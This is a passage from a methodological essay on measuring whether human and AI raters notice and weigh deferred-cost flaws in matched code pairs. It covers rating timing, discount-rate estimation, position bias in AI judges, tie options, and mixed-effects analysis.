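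More recent evidence about people is less direct. *Technical Debt Risks in AI-Assisted Software Development* (2026) surveyed practitioners: 89.8 percent said they always or often verify AI-generated code before using it, and 78.1 percent reported manual review. The paper warns that these answers describe practices, not how well the practices prevent technical debt. Developers in CodePrefBench also checked the code but still saw no difference in most of the security pairs.

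Whether a rater notices the flaw also depends on the rater. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), people corrected labels suggested by an AI system. Those with a more favourable view of AI left more of its errors uncorrected, while bonuses for the best performers made no meaningful difference. Researchers who want a higher n may therefore do better to choose different raters than to pay the same ones more.

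### Ratings before and after the outcome

Raters can also judge the same output twice, once at handover and once after learning what happened. In the shopping study by Liang and colleagues, only the chatbot trained on immediate feedback received lower ratings the second time. Its customers also did worse on an objective measure, averaging −0.16 compared with 0.43 for the other chatbot's customers. The measure gave −1 for buying an unsuitable product, 0 for buying nothing, and up to 1 for buying a suitable one at the lowest available price.

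The fall in ratings shows that these shoppers cared about the outcome. They had rated the two chatbots equally because they couldn't see the product's features, so n was close to zero and s was high. In a matched pair the flaw is visible, so a tie could have any of the three explanations, and a second rating can help tell them apart. Raters first choose between the two billing programs, then read that the tax rate changed and a wrong formula went unnoticed for a month, and then choose again. Those who switch to the clean version had missed the flaw, failed to foresee its consequences, or thought it unlikely to matter.

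If every rater sees an unlikely problem happen, their second choices will overstate its risk. If the tax rate has a 25 percent chance of changing, the researcher can show the change to a random quarter of the raters and tell the rest that the rate stayed the same. Each rater's second choice still reflects only the outcome that rater saw, but the average across all raters weights the change by its actual probability.

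*Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (2026) argues for collecting judgments over time because a single rating can mislead when the consequences arrive later. But a real two-year follow-up would outlast several generations of AI models, so most studies will have to simulate the outcome, as Liang and colleagues did when training their second chatbot.

### What reviewers' emotions can't show

Huang and colleagues call reviewers' milder reactions to AI agents' redundant code a "blind spot", which would mean a low n in the model. Their data don't test that explanation.

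One study measured redundancy in 617 changes to a single project by comparing each new function with every existing one and recording the closest match. It separately used a classifier trained on general English to measure emotions in comments on 3,858 changes across many projects. Most comments were neutral, whether an agent or a human had made the change. Comments on agents' changes showed more joy and sadness, while comments on human changes showed more anger, disgust, fear and surprise.

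This comparison doesn't connect the redundancy of a particular change with the comments on it. Reviewers may have missed the duplication. Or they may have noticed it and politely asked for a correction, accepted it because an agent would maintain the code, or seen little point in getting angry at a machine. A better test would check whether reviewers mention duplication more often in changes that contain more of it.

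### Why a perfect match gives no discount rate

A discount rate describes how quickly a cost loses weight as it moves further into the future. It is tempting to read one from matched pairs, with a weak preference for the clean version taken as a sign of steep discounting. A perfectly matched pair can't supply this number. For a rater who has noticed the flaw, the advantage of the clean version is

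advantage = D(t) · p · C

where C is the size of the cost, p is the probability the rater assigns to it, and D(t) is the weight of a cost after a delay t compared with the same cost today. The advantage is positive whenever D(t) is above zero. A rater who gives a cost in two years 95 percent of its present weight will choose the clean version, and so will one who gives it 5 percent, because the flawed version offers nothing in return.

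To estimate a rater's discount rate, a researcher has to give the flawed version a compensating benefit now. Suppose a tax change is certain to happen in one year, and the flawed version will then require ten hours of extra work but saves some hours today. The researcher varies the saving until the rater is indifferent between the two versions. If that happens at six hours, the discount factor D is 0.6, and the annual discount rate is 1/0.6 − 1, or 67 percent. But this estimate depends on what the rater believes. If the rater thinks the tax change is only 75 percent likely, then 6 = D × 0.75 × 10, so D is 0.8 and the rate is 25 percent.

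These pairs no longer have equal immediate quality, so the researcher needs a separate set to test whether raters give the future any weight at all.

The alternative is to keep the match and vary the delay. Raters' choices are noisy, and under the reward-model formula a larger advantage for one version produces a more lopsided split. The formula measures that advantage by the log-odds, the natural logarithm of the share choosing the clean version divided by the share choosing the flawed one. If 90 percent of fully informed raters choose the clean version when the cost is immediate, the log-odds are ln 9, or 2.20. If 75 percent choose it when the cost is two years away, they are ln 3, or 1.10. The ratio is one half, so a two-year delay halves the weight of the cost, and the annual discount rate is about 41 percent. This estimate holds only if the noise follows the formula and raters consider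 the cost equally likely at both dates, but many will suspect that somebody will replace the program before two years are up.

Developers seem to discount later costs, at least in questionnaires. Becker (2019), in *Temporal Discounting in Technical Debt*, asked software practitioners about choices with consequences at different times. Discounting was widespread but varied notably between individuals, so an average rate would describe few of them well.

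### Side by side or one at a time

Showing the two versions side by side probably raises n, as the scoring test in *Tampered ML* suggests. Highlighting the changed lines should raise it further, and can serve as the condition that points out the flaw without explaining its later consequences.

To learn what happens in normal use, the researcher can show each rater only one version and compare the two groups' average scores. This takes more raters. If raters' scores have a standard deviation of 1 point, a study needs about 390 ratings of each version to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of 0.2 points.

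Side-by-side comparison can also produce a preference between answers of nearly equal quality. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), two AI judges scored pairs of answers on a ten-point scale. The average gap was 0.19 points for GPT-4o-mini and 0.36 for GPT-4.1-mini, and neither judge rated one group of answers significantly higher overall. When the same judges had to choose a winner from each pair, they often chose a different one when asked again. *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025) found that AI judges did not declare ties even between responses matched in quality. Adding an attractive but irrelevant feature to a response also changed which one the judges preferred far more often when they compared two responses directly than when they scored each separately.

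People have similar trouble with close comparisons. In *Compare without Despair* (2024), 30 raters compared summaries of articles and dialogues and could say they had no preference. Their choices were less consistent when the summaries were harder to tell apart. Matched pairs are hard to tell apart by design, so single judgments of them will be especially unreliable.

Raters should be able to declare a tie. Ties made up 74 percent of the results for CodePrefBench's security pairs. Without the option to tie, those results would have looked like random choices and would have hidden that developers were usually right when they saw a difference. Counting a tie as half a vote for each version keeps the result comparable with the model. However, a rater who sees the repeated formula but doesn't mind it will also declare a tie, so the researcher should then ask which differences the rater saw.

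#### Balancing the order

A judge who always picks the first text will appear to prefer the clean version if it comes first in 60 percent of comparisons. Balancing the order removes this false preference, but the judge's habit still hides any real preference. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) examined 27 sets of choices by AI models and found that order alone determined the choice on 8 to 84 percent of items across the sets, with a median of 40 percent. Excluding those items changed a result by 14.5 percentage points on average.

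If order decides the choice in 40 percent of pairs, the median figure, a judge who chooses the clean version in 70 percent of the remaining pairs would score 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.7, or 62 percent. The second invented group had the same score because of inattention. An AI judge should see every pair in both orders, and the researcher should report how often its answer changed. A person would remember the first viewing, so each person should see a pair only once, with the two versions in random order.

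#### Repeating a few pairs

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that annotators often answer without having a real opinion, because the task demands an answer. They recommend repeating items in a later session, rewording them and changing their order to see whether the answers stay the same. In ratings of how harmful certain prompts were, leaving out the least consistent annotators reversed the majority verdict on 18.6 percent of prompts.

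Asking each rater to choose twice can also help to separate whether raters notice the flaw from how they weigh it, without telling them about it. Suppose that a share n of raters notice the flaw and make the same choice both times, while the others guess afresh. A rater's two choices will then agree with probability (1 + n)/2, which is 65 percent in the first invented group and 80 percent in the second. This calculation fails if raters who notice the flaw are undecided and change their minds, so it can support the disclosed condition but not replace it.

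### Raters and pairs are both samples

A study with 1,000 raters and 20 pairs still contains only 20 examples of deferred-cost flaws. Judd, Westfall and Kenny, in *Treating stimuli as a random factor in social psychology* (2012), point out that psychologists routinely show people a sample of faces or words meant to represent a wider category, but seldom account for that sampling in their analysis. Matched pairs are also a sample, because the researcher wants to know about deferred costs in general and another builder would have written different pairs.

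Suppose the average effect of the flaws is 10 percentage points, and the true effect varies from pair to pair with a standard deviation of 15 points. With 20 pairs, the 95 percent confidence interval for the average runs from about 3 to 17 points, however many people rate each pair. With 200 pairs, it runs from about 8 to 12. Treating every choice as independent would give a much narrower interval for the 20 pairs, and a second study with new pairs could easily produce an average outside it.

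The standard solution is a mixed-effects model, a regression that estimates the average effect together with how much raters and pairs vary around it:

log-odds of choosing clean = a + b·(order) + rater's deviation + pair's deviation

Order is coded as +½ when the clean version comes first and −½ when it comes second, so a is the preference with order balanced and b is the effect of position. *Experiments with More Than One Random Factor* (Judd, Westfall and Kenny, 2017) describes designs for such studies and how to calculate their statistical power.

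Running one AI rater 1,000 times gives a precise estimate of that model's preference, but the sample still contains only one rater. A claim about AI raters in general needs several models, preferably from different developers, because models that share training data may also share blind spots.
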